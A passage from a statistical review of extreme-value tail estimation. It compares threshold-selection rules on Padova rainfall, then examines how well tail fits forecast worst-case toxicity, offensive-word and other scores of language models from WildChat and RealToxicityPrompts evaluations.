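Murphy and colleagues compared the rule with two leading alternatives in simulations. In their hardest case, 279 of 1,000 observations lay above the true threshold, and the density had no visible break there. At R = 100, the rule's root-mean-square forecast error was 3.0, compared with 4.5 and 5.6 for the alternatives. The rule recovered the threshold itself far better than the alternatives only when the density jumped at that point, which Belzile and Davison consider rare in real data.

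Equal spacing gives the far tail little weight. Only five of the 500 probabilities lie in the top 1% of the excesses, so a threshold can do well on this measure even if the highest observations fit poorly. At Padova, the rule selects the lowest candidate threshold. A variant by Collings and colleagues that puts more weight on the highest quantiles reduces the number of exceedances from 663 to 332.

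Murphy and colleagues also measured the uncertainty from choosing the threshold. They resampled the whole data set 200 times, chose a new threshold each time and simulated new excesses from each fit. In the hardest case at R = 100, nominal 95% intervals that treated the threshold as known contained the true value 79% of the time. Accounting for the choice of threshold raised coverage to 94% and made the intervals 62% wider.

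With 2,000 normal observations, the corresponding figures were only 51% and 76%. Resampling accounts for disagreement among the thresholds, but it cannot remove a bias they all share.

### Forecasts from 48 to 348 mm

The table shows selected results for Padova. The rows above the variance-drop rule use generalized Pareto fits. The rows from that rule down use a power law with Weissman's quantile formula, and all of these except Wager's use Hill's estimate of ξ.

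| Rule | Threshold (mm) | k | ξ | 100-year level (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile discrepancy | 13.6 | 663 | 0.08 | 109.5 |
| Mean-excess regression | 13.6 | 663 | 0.08 | 109.5 |
| Tail-weighted quantile discrepancy | 22.5 | 332 | 0.12 | 114.8 |
| L-moment matching | 37.9 | 100 | 0.24 | 124.6 |
| Bootstrap check of fit | 53.1 | 34 | 0.09 | 117.4 |
| Variance drop | 78.8 | 7 | 0.25 | 118.3 |
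| Trimming | 76.6 | 10 | 0.20 | 114.0 |
| Double bootstrap | 58.2 | 28 | 0.24 | 118.1 |
| Hall–Welsh | 48.5 | 41 | 0.31 | 139.9 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance | 31.6 | 167 | 0.32 | 146.0 |
| Reiss–Thomas, squared differences | 16.0 | 548 | 0.51 | 347.8 |
| Wager | 16.1 | 541 | 0.25 | 69.8 |

L-moments are summary statistics based on weighted averages of the ordered data. The Reiss–Thomas rule selects a k where the Hill estimates stay close to their median.

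Across all the generalized Pareto fits in the review, k ranges from 34 to 663, but the 100-year level varies only from 108 to 125 mm. The power-law forecasts of that level range from 48 to 348 mm. Most of the difference comes from the estimator. At a threshold of 16 mm and with almost the same observations, a generalized Pareto fit gives 110 mm and Hill's estimator gives 348 mm. The local power-law slope of rainfall is about 0.76 just above 16 mm and falls toward 0.08 farther into the tail. Hill's estimator averages over this change, and Weissman's formula then extrapolates as if the slope stayed at that average.

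This particular problem does not arise with elicitation scores, because Hill's estimate for exp(ψ) amounts to an exponential fit to ψ. The corresponding method for rainfall would fit an exponential tail to the totals themselves. With k = 663, this gives a forecast of about 94 mm, below all the generalized Pareto forecasts, so fixing ξ at zero has a drawback here too.

The record contradicts the lowest forecasts. A rule by Beirlant, Vynckier and Teugels gives 48 mm, but rainfall exceeded that level more than 40 times in 139 summers. Wager's rule gives 70 mm, which at least ten totals exceeded. Both forecasts combine another estimate of ξ with Weissman's formula. Belzile and Davison found that this formula works poorly with Wager's estimator. A developer can similarly check a fit by comparing the fitted line with the observed scores at values of n below m.

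Passing this check does not make a long forecast reliable. Three of the generalized Pareto fits have 100-year levels that differ by only 15 mm, but when we extend them to R = 1,000, they give about 300 mm (k = 663), 350 mm (k = 34) and 760 mm (k = 100). Forecasting rainfall over such a period would be absurd, but extrapolating from 1,000 queries to a million uses the same ratio.

### How the search range changes the variance-drop rule

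Danielsson, Ergun and colleagues (2019), in *Tail Index Estimation*, automated the search for a plateau in a Hill plot. For each k, their rule compares the estimate of 1/ξ at k with the estimates in a window just after it, usually 1% of the sample long. It picks the smallest k for which more than 90% of the estimates in the window are within 0.3 of the estimate at k. Belzile and Davison instead describe the rule as picking the largest such k.

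At Padova, the rule gives k = 54 when it uses all the non-zero rainfall data and k = 20 when the search covers only values below 1,000. The comparison table gives k = 7. The estimates of ξ are similar, at 0.29, 0.28 and 0.25, but the 100-year level is about 138 mm at k = 54 and 118 mm at k = 7.

The window's length may explain part of this sensitivity. The window would hold 33 estimates for 3,311 observations but only ten for 1,000, and ten overlapping estimates can easily agree. The fixed tolerance is also a problem, because doubling every elicitation score would halve 1/ξ and its noise, so the rule would tend to stop earlier even though the best k would not have changed.

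Danielsson and colleagues tested their method on simulated samples of 10,000 observations from a Student's t-distribution with a true 1/ξ of 4. They report an average estimate of 3.48, compared with 2.64 for Drees–Kaufmann and 2.52 for the double bootstrap. Their method was less biased in this test, but the averages don't measure the noise from a small k.

In a revised *Tail Index Estimation*, Danielsson, Ergun and de Vries (2024) also tested samples in which only the top 1% followed a power law and the rest were exponential. They report that the variance-drop rule located the change well. This result favors the rule when the most dangerous queries form a distinct group, provided the analyst also tries several search ranges.

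### When an unbounded tail looks bounded

The normal distribution's tail is exponential in the limit but still curves at practical depths. The curvature shows in the tail's local scale, the reciprocal of the rate at which log survival falls. This scale is constant for an exponential distribution. For a normal distribution measured in standard deviations, it shrinks from 0.57 at the one-in-10 level to 0.38 at the one-in-100 level. A shrinking scale is typical of a tail with an upper bound.

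The penultimate approximation uses a generalized Pareto distribution whose ξ equals the slope of the local scale at the threshold. For the normal distribution, this ξ is −0.27 at the one-in-10 level and −0.13 at the one-in-100 level. Belzile and Davison fitted ten million simulated exceedances of the one-in-100 level and estimated ξ at −0.09.

The next table extends that fit and an exponential fit from the same threshold.

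| Level | True normal score | Exponential fit | Generalized Pareto fit, ξ = −0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 4.75 | 5.45 | 4.65 |
| One in a billion | 6.00 | 7.79 | 5.50 |

The generalized Pareto fit is much closer at both levels, but it implies that no score can exceed about 6.5, although the normal distribution has no upper limit. It therefore underestimates the probability of extreme scores, and the error grows farther into the tail. An analyst with 1,000 scores also could not estimate ξ this precisely, because at k = 100 the standard error is about 0.09, as large as the estimate.

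For other distributions, fixing ξ at its limit makes the forecast too low. The lognormal, for example, also has a limiting ξ of zero. With a threshold that keeps the top 20% of observations, an exponential tail (ξ = 0) gives half the true one-in-1,000 value, while a fitted ξ of 0.28 gives 103% of it. A developer who knew the limiting ξ would still need to check whether it fits the part of the tail their data reach.

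### Why estimates of ρ are so noisy

Belzile and Davison conclude that second-order quantities such as ρ and A(t) are extremely difficult to estimate and seem impossible to use in data analysis. The earlier Hall–Welsh example, with ξ = 0.5, ρ = −0.5 and m = 1,000, shows why. The average Hill estimate rises by 0.044 between k = 100 and k = 200, and by 0.062 between k = 200 and k = 400. ρ can be calculated from the ratio of the second increase to the first, which is about 1.4 here and would be 2 if ρ were −1. But noise in the first increase alone has a standard deviation of about 0.042, so one sample is not enough to distinguish the two values of ρ.

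Noise in estimates of the second-order quantities affects the rules that use them. At Padova, Hall's bootstrap with ρ fixed at −1 gives k = 131 and a 100-year level of 147 mm, while a version that estimates the second-order quantities gives k = 265 and 176 mm. Fixing ρ makes a rule more stable, but different rules that fix it can still give very different values of k. The trimming rule also fixes ρ at −1 and gives k = 10.

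In the simulations, however, two rules that minimize an estimated mean squared error had consistently low relative errors for high quantiles, although they could fail catastrophically on particular data sets.

### The best rules in simulation

For the generalized Pareto methods, Belzile and Davison simulated samples of 2,000 from 16 distributions and forecast the one-in-1,000 quantile. They compared each method's error with that of an oracle, which uses the true distribution to find the threshold that gives the most accurate forecasts. The oracle usually kept the top 10 to 13% of the data.

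The rules' typical errors were 1.6 to 2.0 times the oracle's on exponential data and 3.5 to 5.4 times the oracle's on data from the slowly converging log-gamma distribution. Many rules performed similarly because they often chose the lowest candidate threshold.

Belzile and Davison single out the tail-weighted quantile-discrepancy rule and two Bayesian methods by Northrop, Attalides and Jonathan. Both Bayesian methods measure how well a fit predicts left-out observations, but one uses the threshold with the best predictions and the other averages over thresholds. Averaging was competitive in every scenario, although it weighted most candidate thresholds nearly equally. The quantile-discrepancy rule and Wadsworth's test for changes in ξ also did well relative to the oracle, but Wadsworth's test returned no threshold about a third of the time.

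Among the power-law methods, a test by Guillou and Hall gave the smallest relative bias in the forecast quantile. A rule that minimizes the largest quantile difference had the lowest mean squared error for ξ below 0.25, and the trimming rule had the lowest for ξ of 0.5 or more. Drees–Kaufmann returned no valid k in about 80% of cases with default settings, so it is less useful as a check unless the developer sets its parameters by hand, as Boucheron and Thomas did in their more favorable simulations.

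These simulations used m = 2,000 and n = 1,000 (R = 0.5). They show which rules describe the observed tail well but involve no extrapolation.

### Wet spells and near-duplicate prompts

Heavy rain often falls on several days in a row, so ten high totals may come from only four storms. *Model misspecification in peaks over threshold analysis* (Süveges and Davison, 2010) describes this clustering with the extremal index, the reciprocal of the average number of exceedances in a cluster. At an index of 0.3, for example, 100 exceedances form about 30 clusters. A common remedy is to group exceedances that occur close together and keep only the highest in each group.

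The grouping distance is another setting to choose. Süveges and Davison test combinations of distance and threshold by checking whether two estimates of the same variance agree. The test's approximation works well with at least 80 exceedances, so the test would have little power to detect a problem among ten top scores. In Belzile and Davison's simulations, correlation between successive observations generally had little effect on the threshold for generalized Pareto fits, but ignoring it made forecasts of high quantiles much too high.

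Evaluation queries have no natural time order, but they can cluster through shared wording. WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots, contains many near-duplicates. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) found one prompt template in as many as 81,196 conversations. *From Chat Logs to Collective Insights* (2025) removed near-duplicates, which reduced about 990,000 conversations to 520,000. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) filtered a larger version of WildChat for repeated phrases, which reduced 1,016,665 English conversations to 247,830.

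These duplicates remove more information when their scores are more similar. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains that a perfectly correlated cluster counts as one observation, while an uncorrelated cluster loses nothing. For an average score, clusters of size g with correlation c reduce m queries to an effective m/[1 + (g − 1)c]. With 1,000 queries in groups of ten and a correlation of 0.5, this is about 182. The same concern applies to pass-or-fail tests, for which *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates the strength of evidence from approximately independent trials.

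The top scores can be more clustered than the rest if one template is unusually dangerous. In the hypothetical model with σ = 0.3, a forecast for a million queries based on ten independent top scores has a one-standard-error range of roughly 0.40 to 0.85. If the ten scores came from four groups of near-identical prompts, the range would widen to about 0.21 to 0.91.

A developer can group similar prompts and keep the highest score in each group. The forecast then describes groups, so n must be the number of groups expected in deployment, not the number of messages. In back-tests, each group must also stay entirely within either the fitted or the held-out scores. Otherwise, near-copies of the same dangerous prompt can appear in both, making the forecast look more accurate than it is.

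## Widening the fit from 10 to 500 scores: exponential samples and WildChat conversations

The Padova forecasts stayed within the range of the data, so they could not show how a fit's errors grow as it extends beyond that range. Schwarzer and Niekum separated the error of a longer forecast into a part from the fitting method and a part from the shape of the tail. They then measured the total error on real chatbot conversations, and for two of the scores they varied k from 10 to 500, which Jones and colleagues never did.

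### Separating the method's error from the tail's

The depth of a score is y = −log S, so one query in e^y scores higher. The highest of m evaluation scores lies at a depth of about log m, and a forecast for n queries concerns depth log n. If q(y) is the score at depth y, its slope q′(y) is the score gained per unit of depth, or each time queries become 2.72 times rarer. For an exponential tail, q′ equals σ at every depth. In the hypothetical model σ is 0.3, so the one-in-10,000 query scores log 10 × 0.3 ≈ 0.69 higher than the one-in-1,000 query.

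For a smooth tail, Schwarzer and Niekum show that the error of the Gumbel-tail method is

forecast − highest deployment score = rank term + curvature term + remainder

with q′ and its rate of change, q″, taken at depth log m.

The rank term arises because the analyst knows each score's rank but not its depth. The highest of 1,000 scores might be a one-in-300 score or a one-in-5,000 score, and the depth of the highest deployment score is just as uncertain. In units of q′, the rank term's distribution depends only on k, R and the rule for assigning depths to ranks, so it is the same for every continuous score distribution.

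The curvature term is proportional to −q″. A straight line therefore ends up too high if the slope falls with depth, as it does for normal scores, and too low if the slope rises.

The remainder is negligible when the slope changes slowly relative to its size. In simulations with k = 10 and R = 10, the remainder stayed within 0.05 q′ for exponential and lognormal tails. For power-law tails and tails with an upper limit, it can be as large as the rank term, no matter how many queries the evaluation has. Rare kinds of query that are missing from the evaluation add another term, which smooth tails don't have.

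### Overshooting an exactly exponential tail

An exponential tail has no curvature, so the straight line is the correct model and all of the error comes from the rank term. The average error is still well above zero. The table gives it for k = 10, in units of q′.

| R | Error against the highest deployment score | Error against the one-in-n score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 1.37 |
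| 100 | 1.53 | 2.10 |
| 1,000 | 2.26 | 2.83 |

The columns differ by 0.58 because the highest of n scores is on average 0.58 deeper than log n. Schwarzer and Niekum checked these values with a million simulated evaluations of 10,000 scores each, and the simulated averages agreed with them to within about 0.005.

In the hypothetical model, with 1,000 evaluation queries and 100,000 in deployment, the highest deployment score averages 0.44, which corresponds to an elicitation probability of 0.52. The forecast score averages 0.89, or a probability of 0.66.

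Most of this overshoot comes from the plotting positions, the survival values that the analyst assigns to the ranked scores. The usual choice is the Weibull position, i/(m + 1), which Schwarzer and Niekum infer from a figure that Jones and colleagues used. It equals the average survival at the i-th highest score. But the line is fitted to the logarithm of survival, and the logarithm of the average survival differs from the average log survival. On average, the highest score lies one unit deeper than the second highest, which lies half a unit deeper than the third. The Weibull positions put these scores only 0.69 and 0.41 units apart. Over ten scores, the average span is 2.83 units, but the positions cover only 2.30. The scores therefore seem to rise faster with depth than they do. At k = 10, this alone makes the slope 21% too steep on average.

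The direction of the regression also makes the slope steeper. Jones and colleagues regress log survival on the score and then solve the line for the score. Regressing the score on log survival instead would give a slope equal to theirs multiplied by the squared correlation between the two. That correlation is below 1 unless the points lie exactly on a line, so the inverted regression always gives the steeper forecast. Together, the two effects make the slope 32% too steep on average.

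The table's values follow from this slope. With k = 10, the line pivots around a depth 1.51 units short of log m, where it is 0.16 q′ too high. At R = 100, the one-in-n score lies log 100 + 1.51 = 6.12 units beyond the pivot, so the overshoot is (0.16 + 0.32 × 6.12) q′, or about 2.1 q′.

In the forecast worked by hand, the line through the ten scores had a slope of 1/2.775 = 0.360 and gave a probability of 0.80 for the one-in-a-million query, where the true value is 0.68. Regressing the scores on the Weibull positions gives almost the same slope, 0.358, because those ten points happen to lie nearly on a line. Regressing them on their average depths gives a slope of 0.296 and a forecast of 0.67. The scores had looked too spread out for the true tail only because the Weibull positions were too close together.

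### Forecasts without the overshoot

Weissman's formula, which adds H log(kR) to the (k + 1)-th highest score, avoids almost all of this bias. For an exponential tail, H equals σ on average, so the only average error comes from the starting score. Its average depth is

(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m) − (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k)

For large m and k = 10, this is log m + 0.577 − 2.929. The formula then adds log(10R) = log R + 2.303, giving log n − 0.049. For any R, the forecast is therefore about 0.05 q′ below the one-in-n score on average. At R = 100, the Gumbel-tail line is 2.10 q′ above the one-in-n score. Against the highest deployment score, which is usually higher than the one-in-n score, Weissman's average error is −0.63 q′ and the Gumbel-tail line's is +1.53 q′.

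For a single forecast, noise matters more than either bias. On an exponential tail with k = 10, m = 44 and n = 891, the line's root-mean-square error is about 3.2σ, or a mean squared error of 10.4 in units of q′ squared. The average overshoot accounts for only 1.0 of this, and the randomness of the deployment maximum, which no forecast could remove, accounts for 1.6. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that no method whose forecasts shift and scale with the scores can get below about 5.1 using the same ten scores. Weissman's formula nearly reaches that minimum.

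An analyst who prefers to keep the line can correct it in several ways:

- **Read the line at a smaller deployment size.** At m = 44 and n = 891, reading it at n/2.1 removes the average error and lowers the mean squared error to 7.3. The divisor grows with R. From 1,000 queries to a million, it is about 5.5.
- **Change the positions.** Gringorten's positions, (i − 0.44)/(m + 0.12), leave an average error of only −0.18 q′ at those sizes.
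- **Regress the scores on their average depths.** This removes the bias for every k if the analyst reads the line at the average depth of the deployment maximum, and it lowers the mean squared error to 6.9.

Schwarzer and Niekum prove that no fixed set of positions and reading depths removes the bias of the inverted regression at every k, so the correction has to change with k. Otherwise, part of the difference between forecasts made at two values of k comes from the fitting method rather than the tail.

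### When the slope changes with depth

For k = 10, Schwarzer and Niekum's leading-order formula gives a curvature term of about −5.9 q″ at R = 10, −16.6 q″ at R = 100 and −32.6 q″ at R = 1,000. Normal scores show how much this can add. At the one-in-1,000 level, their slope is 0.30 standard deviations per unit of depth, and it is falling by about 8% of its value per unit. An evaluation of 1,000 normal scores therefore has these average errors, in units of q′:

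| R | Rank term | Curvature term |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 1.53 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 2.26 | 2.7 |

The curvature term grows faster than the rank term as R increases. At R = 10, a developer might reasonably attribute most of the overshoot to the method, but at R = 1,000, correcting the method would remove less than half of it.

### Five scores on WildChat conversations

To see how large these terms are on real text, Schwarzer and Niekum took 1,039,785 conversations from WildChat, including the toxic ones, and kept the first English user message of each. This left 602,365 prompts. They computed five scores:

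- **Answer length:** the length of the chatbot's answer.
- **Toxicity:** a rating from Detoxify, an automatic toxicity classifier.
- **Offensive first word:** the probability that Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, begins its answer with one of 38 blocklisted words. They computed this for the 121,097 prompts from conversations that WildChat or OpenAI's moderation classifier had flagged.
- **Average token surprise:** the average of −log p over the tokens (word pieces) of the recorded answer, where p is the probability that Qwen3-0.6B gave to each token. They computed this for a random 198,656 prompts.
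- **Total surprise:** the sum of the same values over the whole answer.

They converted the toxicity ratings and the offensive-word probabilities to the elicitation-score scale. Length and surprise test whether the top of a natural distribution follows a straight line, though neither measures misbehavior.

They then repeatedly drew 5,000 evaluation prompts and 50,000 deployment prompts, fitted the line to the ten highest evaluation scores, and compared its forecast with the highest deployment score. The table gives the average error in units of q′. For the first column, they drew prompts with replacement, so the same prompt could appear more than once. For the second, they split a shuffled list, so no prompt was repeated.

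| Score | With replacement | Without replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 1.85 | 0.96 |
| Toxicity | 2.46 | 1.60 |
| Offensive first word | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| Average token surprise | 0.83 | 1.13 |
| Total surprise | −0.66 | not reported |

The rank term alone would give 0.79 in every row. Average token surprise is close to that in the first column, and answer length is close to it in the second. Toxicity is well above it in both columns. For answer length, the sampling method makes a difference of 0.89 q′, which is more than the rank term, so a developer who resamples one set of prompts should not draw strong conclusions from an error of that size.

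Total surprise is the only score with a negative average, and its individual errors varied widely. In tests with 25,000 evaluation prompts, the middle 80% of the errors spanned between 2,900 and 4,200 units of surprise.

Schwarzer and Niekum tried to split the rest of each error between the curvature term and the remainder. They estimated q′ and q″ by fitting a quadratic to the scores within a chosen distance of depth log m. For answer length, the split depended almost entirely on that distance.

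| Distance from log m | Curvature term | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −4.71 | +5.75 |
| 0.5 | −1.30 | +2.36 |
| 1.0 | +2.48 | −1.55 |

The two parts always add up to about 1 q′, but even their signs are uncertain. A narrow window holds too few scores to measure the curvature, and a wide one averages over curvature that may be changing. The estimates of q′ stayed within 30% across the three windows, but the split between the two parts was reasonably stable only for average token surprise. An analyst therefore can't correct a forecast by estimating the curvature and subtracting it, at least not from a few dozen scores near the top.

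### Forecasts above a score's upper limit

A tail can also look straight within the evaluation and flatten only further out. Suppose no query in the hypothetical model could have an elicitation probability above 0.29, the level of the one-in-20,000 query. About 95% of evaluations with 1,000 queries would contain no query at that limit, and their top ten scores would look exponential. Even a line with the right slope would then forecast 0.68 for a million queries, more than twice the true worst case.

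Schwarzer and Niekum suggest that such a limit explains the large positive remainders for answer length, toxicity and offensive first words. They ran the same test on numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the average forecast was too high by 12.3 q′. This is only about 0.0025 in absolute terms, because q′ becomes very small near a limit, but it puts the forecast above the maximum of 1. The WildChat scores also thin out increasingly fast near their highest values, as bounded scores do.

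The evidence is weaker when the evaluation size changes and R stays at 10. If the error came only from approximating a smooth tail, it should approach 0.79 q′ steadily as m grows.

| Score | m = 1,000 | m = 5,000 | m = 25,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.58 | 1.85 | 0.99 |
| Toxicity | 1.09 | 2.46 | 0.95 |
| Offensive first word | −2.53 | 0.35 | 3.38 |
| Average token surprise | 1.71 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
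| Total surprise | 1.32 | −0.66 | −2.14 |

Only average token surprise moves steadily toward that value. Schwarzer and Niekum conclude that the other rows fluctuate too much to confirm an upper limit.

The sampling may have created some of the apparent limits. At m = 25,000 and R = 10, each deployment contains 250,000 draws, but only 121,097 prompts have an offensive-word score. If prompts were drawn with replacement, about 87% of these deployments would include the highest-scoring prompt, and none could contain a higher score. The pool would then cap the scores even if the model's true scores had no upper limit. This can also happen in a developer's back-test, so the simulated deployment should be much smaller than the pool, and it is safer to split the pool than to resample it.

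### From ten scores to 500

Schwarzer and Niekum also varied k for two of the scores at R = 10, splitting the prompts without replacement. The errors at k = 10 match those for m = 5,000, so the tail fraction would range from 0.2% at k = 10 to 10% at k = 500.

For answer length, the average error at first closely follows the prediction for an exponential tail. It falls through zero near k = 80 and reaches −1.51 q′ at k = 500. The rank term predicts this fall. The Weibull positions are badly misplaced only for the first few ranks, so their effect fades as the fit includes more scores, and the correlation between scores and positions gets closer to 1. The line approaches the one-in-n score, which the highest deployment score exceeds by 0.58 q′ on average. The average rank term therefore moves from 0.79 q′ toward −0.58 q′.

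But it can't go below that, so something else must explain at least 0.9 q′ of the shortfall at k = 500. The 30% uncertainty in q′ is too small to explain this. The lower scores are probably bunched more closely than the top ones, as in the hypothetical model, where k = 500 also makes the forecast too low.

The error is zero near k = 80 because the excess slope there happens to cancel the gap between the one-in-n score and the average maximum. On a longer extrapolation, the excess slope would have more effect and the cancellation would occur at a larger k, so the zero error is not a reason to choose k = 80.

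For average token surprise, the error rises from 1.13 q′ at k = 10 to 6.65 q′ at k = 500, even though the rank term falls. Schwarzer and Niekum attribute the rise to curvature. Ten scores cover about 2.3 units of depth and 500 cover about 6.2, so a gradual bend that hardly affects the slope over the shorter range can change it considerably over the longer one. The bend must lie mostly among the lower scores, because the estimated curvature term at depth log m is slightly negative (−0.26 q′) and would make the forecast too low. The score must rise faster with depth among those lower scores than near the top, so including them makes the fitted line too steep for the part of the tail being forecast.

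The two scores come from overlapping sets of conversations, yet widening the fit makes one forecast too low and the other much too high. A developer therefore needs to check k separately for each behavior.

### Using k to tell noise from tail shape

Schwarzer and Niekum turn this contrast into a diagnostic. The size of the error is roughly

q′ × (rank error for k and R) + q″ × (curvature error for k and R)

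Using more scores (a larger k) usually reduces the error from rank noise but can increase the error from the tail's shape. If the total error shrinks as k grows, it was mostly rank noise, and if it grows, the tail's shape is the more likely cause. When both matter, the error first falls and then rises.

The table, calculated from Weissman's formula, gives the approximate root-mean-square error in forecasting the one-in-a-million score from 1,000 queries. The exponential column is in units of σ and the normal column in standard deviations.

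| k | Exponential scores | Normal scores |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.8 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| 50 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| 500 | 0.6 | 5.7 |

For exponentially distributed scores, fitting 500 scores instead of 10 cuts the error by a factor of five. For normally distributed scores, the same change multiplies the error by five, and the best k is around 10.

A developer can look for the same pattern in back-tests by repeating the forecasts at several values of k on the same random splits. The comparison should use squared or absolute errors, because the average signed error can pass through zero, as it did for answer length, while individual forecasts remain far off. It should also cover many splits, since with only a few, chance could produce either pattern.

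If the scores have an upper limit beyond the fitted ones, widening the fit removes noise but not the overshoot caused by the limit, so the error levels off above zero and doesn't clearly match either pattern. The back-test won't detect a limit that lies beyond the held-out scores.

### The cost of forecasting too high

*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, an earlier version of Schwarzer and Niekum's paper, described the built-in overshoot as favorable to safety. But a forecast that is too high can delay a harmless release or lead to restrictions that make the model less useful.

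The overshoot can also distort comparisons between models, because it is proportional to q′. Suppose two models have the same one-in-a-million score, but σ is 0.3 for the first and 0.1 for the second. With k = 10 and 1,000 evaluation queries, the average overshoot is 2.83σ, which is 0.85 for the first model and 0.28 for the second. The first would look riskier even though both have the same true risk at that level.

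The revised paper is more cautious. The overshoot is not a reliable safety margin, because its size depends on k, R and the shape of the tail, and on some data it disappears. Schwarzer and Niekum tested eleven open models, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, on 85,601 distinct WildChat prompts marked as toxic. The score was again the probability of an offensive first word. With only 44 evaluation prompts, the median forecast was too low for every model at some deployment sizes. At the worst deployment size for each model, the actual highest probability was between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Model size showed no consistent effect.

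Those forecasts are consistent with the offensive-word error of −2.53 q′ at m = 1,000. If they used the same k = 10, the fit covered 23% of each evaluation, far more than the 0.2% at m = 5,000, where the error was slightly positive. The method's upward bias affected all these forecasts but was too small to offset the difference between the fitted scores and the worst ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore recommend making the forecast as accurate as possible and then adding a margin, or basing the decision on a confidence bound.

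## Toxicity scores of four open models: three false readings of the tail

Fitting a larger fraction of the scores can improve or worsen a forecast, depending on the shape of the tail. A developer might therefore try to measure that shape first, by estimating ξ from the highest scores. Zhou tested how reliable such estimates are when the scores come from language models. He asked whether two models whose answers are equally toxic on average, and equally toxic in the worst tenth, could still differ in tail index.

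The four models were Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and the 12-billion-parameter Mistral-Nemo. Each wrote one continuation for each of 30,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection of sentence openings, and Detoxify rated the toxicity of every continuation from 0 to 1. The same tail statistics apply to these ratings as to elicitation probabilities, although a rating describes a single answer and an elicitation probability covers all the answers a query could produce.

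### Five requirements and two criteria

Before the full runs, Zhou set five requirements that any pair of models had to meet.

| Requirement | Tolerance |
|---|---|
| Similar averages | 95% interval for the difference in mean score lies within ±0.10 |
| Similar worst tenths | 95% interval for the difference in the mean of the top 10% of scores lies within ±0.20 |
| Enough data | At least 500 exceedances for each model |
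| Good fit | Anderson–Darling test of the generalized Pareto fit gives p above 0.05 for each model |
| Stability | Moving the tail fraction by two percentage points either way changes each estimate of ξ by less than 0.05 |

Even then, the tails count as different only if the 95% intervals for ξ do not overlap and the two estimates differ by more than 0.10.

The tolerances for averages and worst tenths are in logits, where a rating s becomes log(s/(1 − s)). When ratings are small, 0.10 logits is a change of about 10%, such as from 0.0030 to 0.0033. Zhou calls these tolerances pre-registered, but adopted the logit scale only after the original scale caused problems. A developer forecasting for a single model needs only the requirements on data, fit and stability.

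### A difference of 0.28 from 100 exceedances

In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, Zhou added random noise to Qwen's internal representation of the input words, at four levels including zero. The top 5% of ratings gave 100 exceedances per level. The estimated tail index was 0.69 without noise and 0.97 at the 25% level, a difference of 0.28. All four samples passed the fit test, with p-values from 0.61 to 0.86. With 30,000 prompts, the two estimates were 0.907 and 0.916, and the difference shrank to 0.009.

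Chance easily explains the pilot result. Each estimate had a standard error, (1 + ξ)/√k, of about 0.18. If all four noise levels had the same tail index, four such estimates would typically differ by about 0.37 from lowest to highest, which is more than the 0.28 Zhou saw. The fit test could not reveal this because it checks whether some generalized Pareto distribution matches the sample, and one can match an unrepresentative sample well. The pilot had fewer than 500 exceedances, and it would also have failed the interval criterion because the intervals 0.24 to 1.00 and 0.65 to 1.33 overlap widely.

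The same standard error shows how many exceedances a comparison needs. The variances of two independent estimates add, so with k exceedances for each model, the standard error of their difference is

(1 + ξ)√(2/k)

A two-sided test at the 5% level detects a difference only if the estimates are at least 1.96 standard errors apart. A normally distributed estimate falls more than 0.84 standard errors below its true value 20% of the time. To succeed in 80% of studies, the true difference Δ must therefore be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Setting Δ equal to that and solving for k gives

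k = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²(1 + ξ)²/Δ²

For ξ = 0, this is about 15.7/Δ². Detecting a difference of 0.10 takes 1,570 exceedances per model, which is the top 5% of 31,400 prompts. Detecting a difference of 0.05 takes four times as many. Zhou says 30,000 prompts give 1,570 exceedances, but 5% of 30,000 is 1,500. Using 1,500 lowers the chance of detecting a difference of 0.10 only from 80% to 78%.

These calculations rely on large-sample theory. *On maximum likelihood estimation of the extreme value index* proves that the estimate is approximately normal in large samples and credits an earlier proof to Smith (1987). Zhou notes that the formula for the standard error holds only for ξ above −1/2.

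For the ten scores that Jones and colleagues used, the formula gives a standard error of 1/√10, or 0.32, when ξ = 0, so a 95% interval would extend about 0.62 either side of the estimate. Ten scores are therefore too few to test whether a tail is exponential, because an estimate of zero would be compatible with both a power law (ξ = 0.5) and a tail with an upper limit (ξ = −0.5). At R = 1,000, the forecast is 9.2 scale units above the threshold when ξ = 0. Lowering ξ by one standard error reduces that to 3.0, and raising it by the same amount increases it to 55.

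Testing one tail against a fixed value takes half as many exceedances as comparing two tails. Distinguishing ξ = 0.1 from zero 80% of the time still takes about 780 exceedances, most of the scores in a 1,000-query evaluation.

### Heavy tails on one scale, light tails on another

With all 30,000 prompts, noise was no longer the main problem. On Detoxify's original scale, the top 5% of ratings gave tail indices near 1 for every model, which would mean extremely heavy tails, but three of the four fits failed the Anderson–Darling test. Zhou then converted the ratings to logits, which have no upper limit, and fitted the top 1%.

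| Model | ξ, original scale, top 5% | Fit test p | ξ, logit scale, top 1% | 95% interval | Fit test p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.907 | 0.080 | −0.004 | −0.134 to 0.110 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.976 | 0.020 | −0.055 | −0.229 to 0.047 | 0.27 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.934 | 0.004 | −0.099 | −0.217 to −0.013 | 0.83 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 1.210 | 0.002 | −0.179 | −0.273 to −0.088 | 0.25 |

Zhou concludes that the true tails are light, with ξ near zero. But the intervals for ξ lie entirely below zero for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo. Their scores may have an upper limit even in logits, or their tails may still be approaching an exponential form, as a normal tail does.

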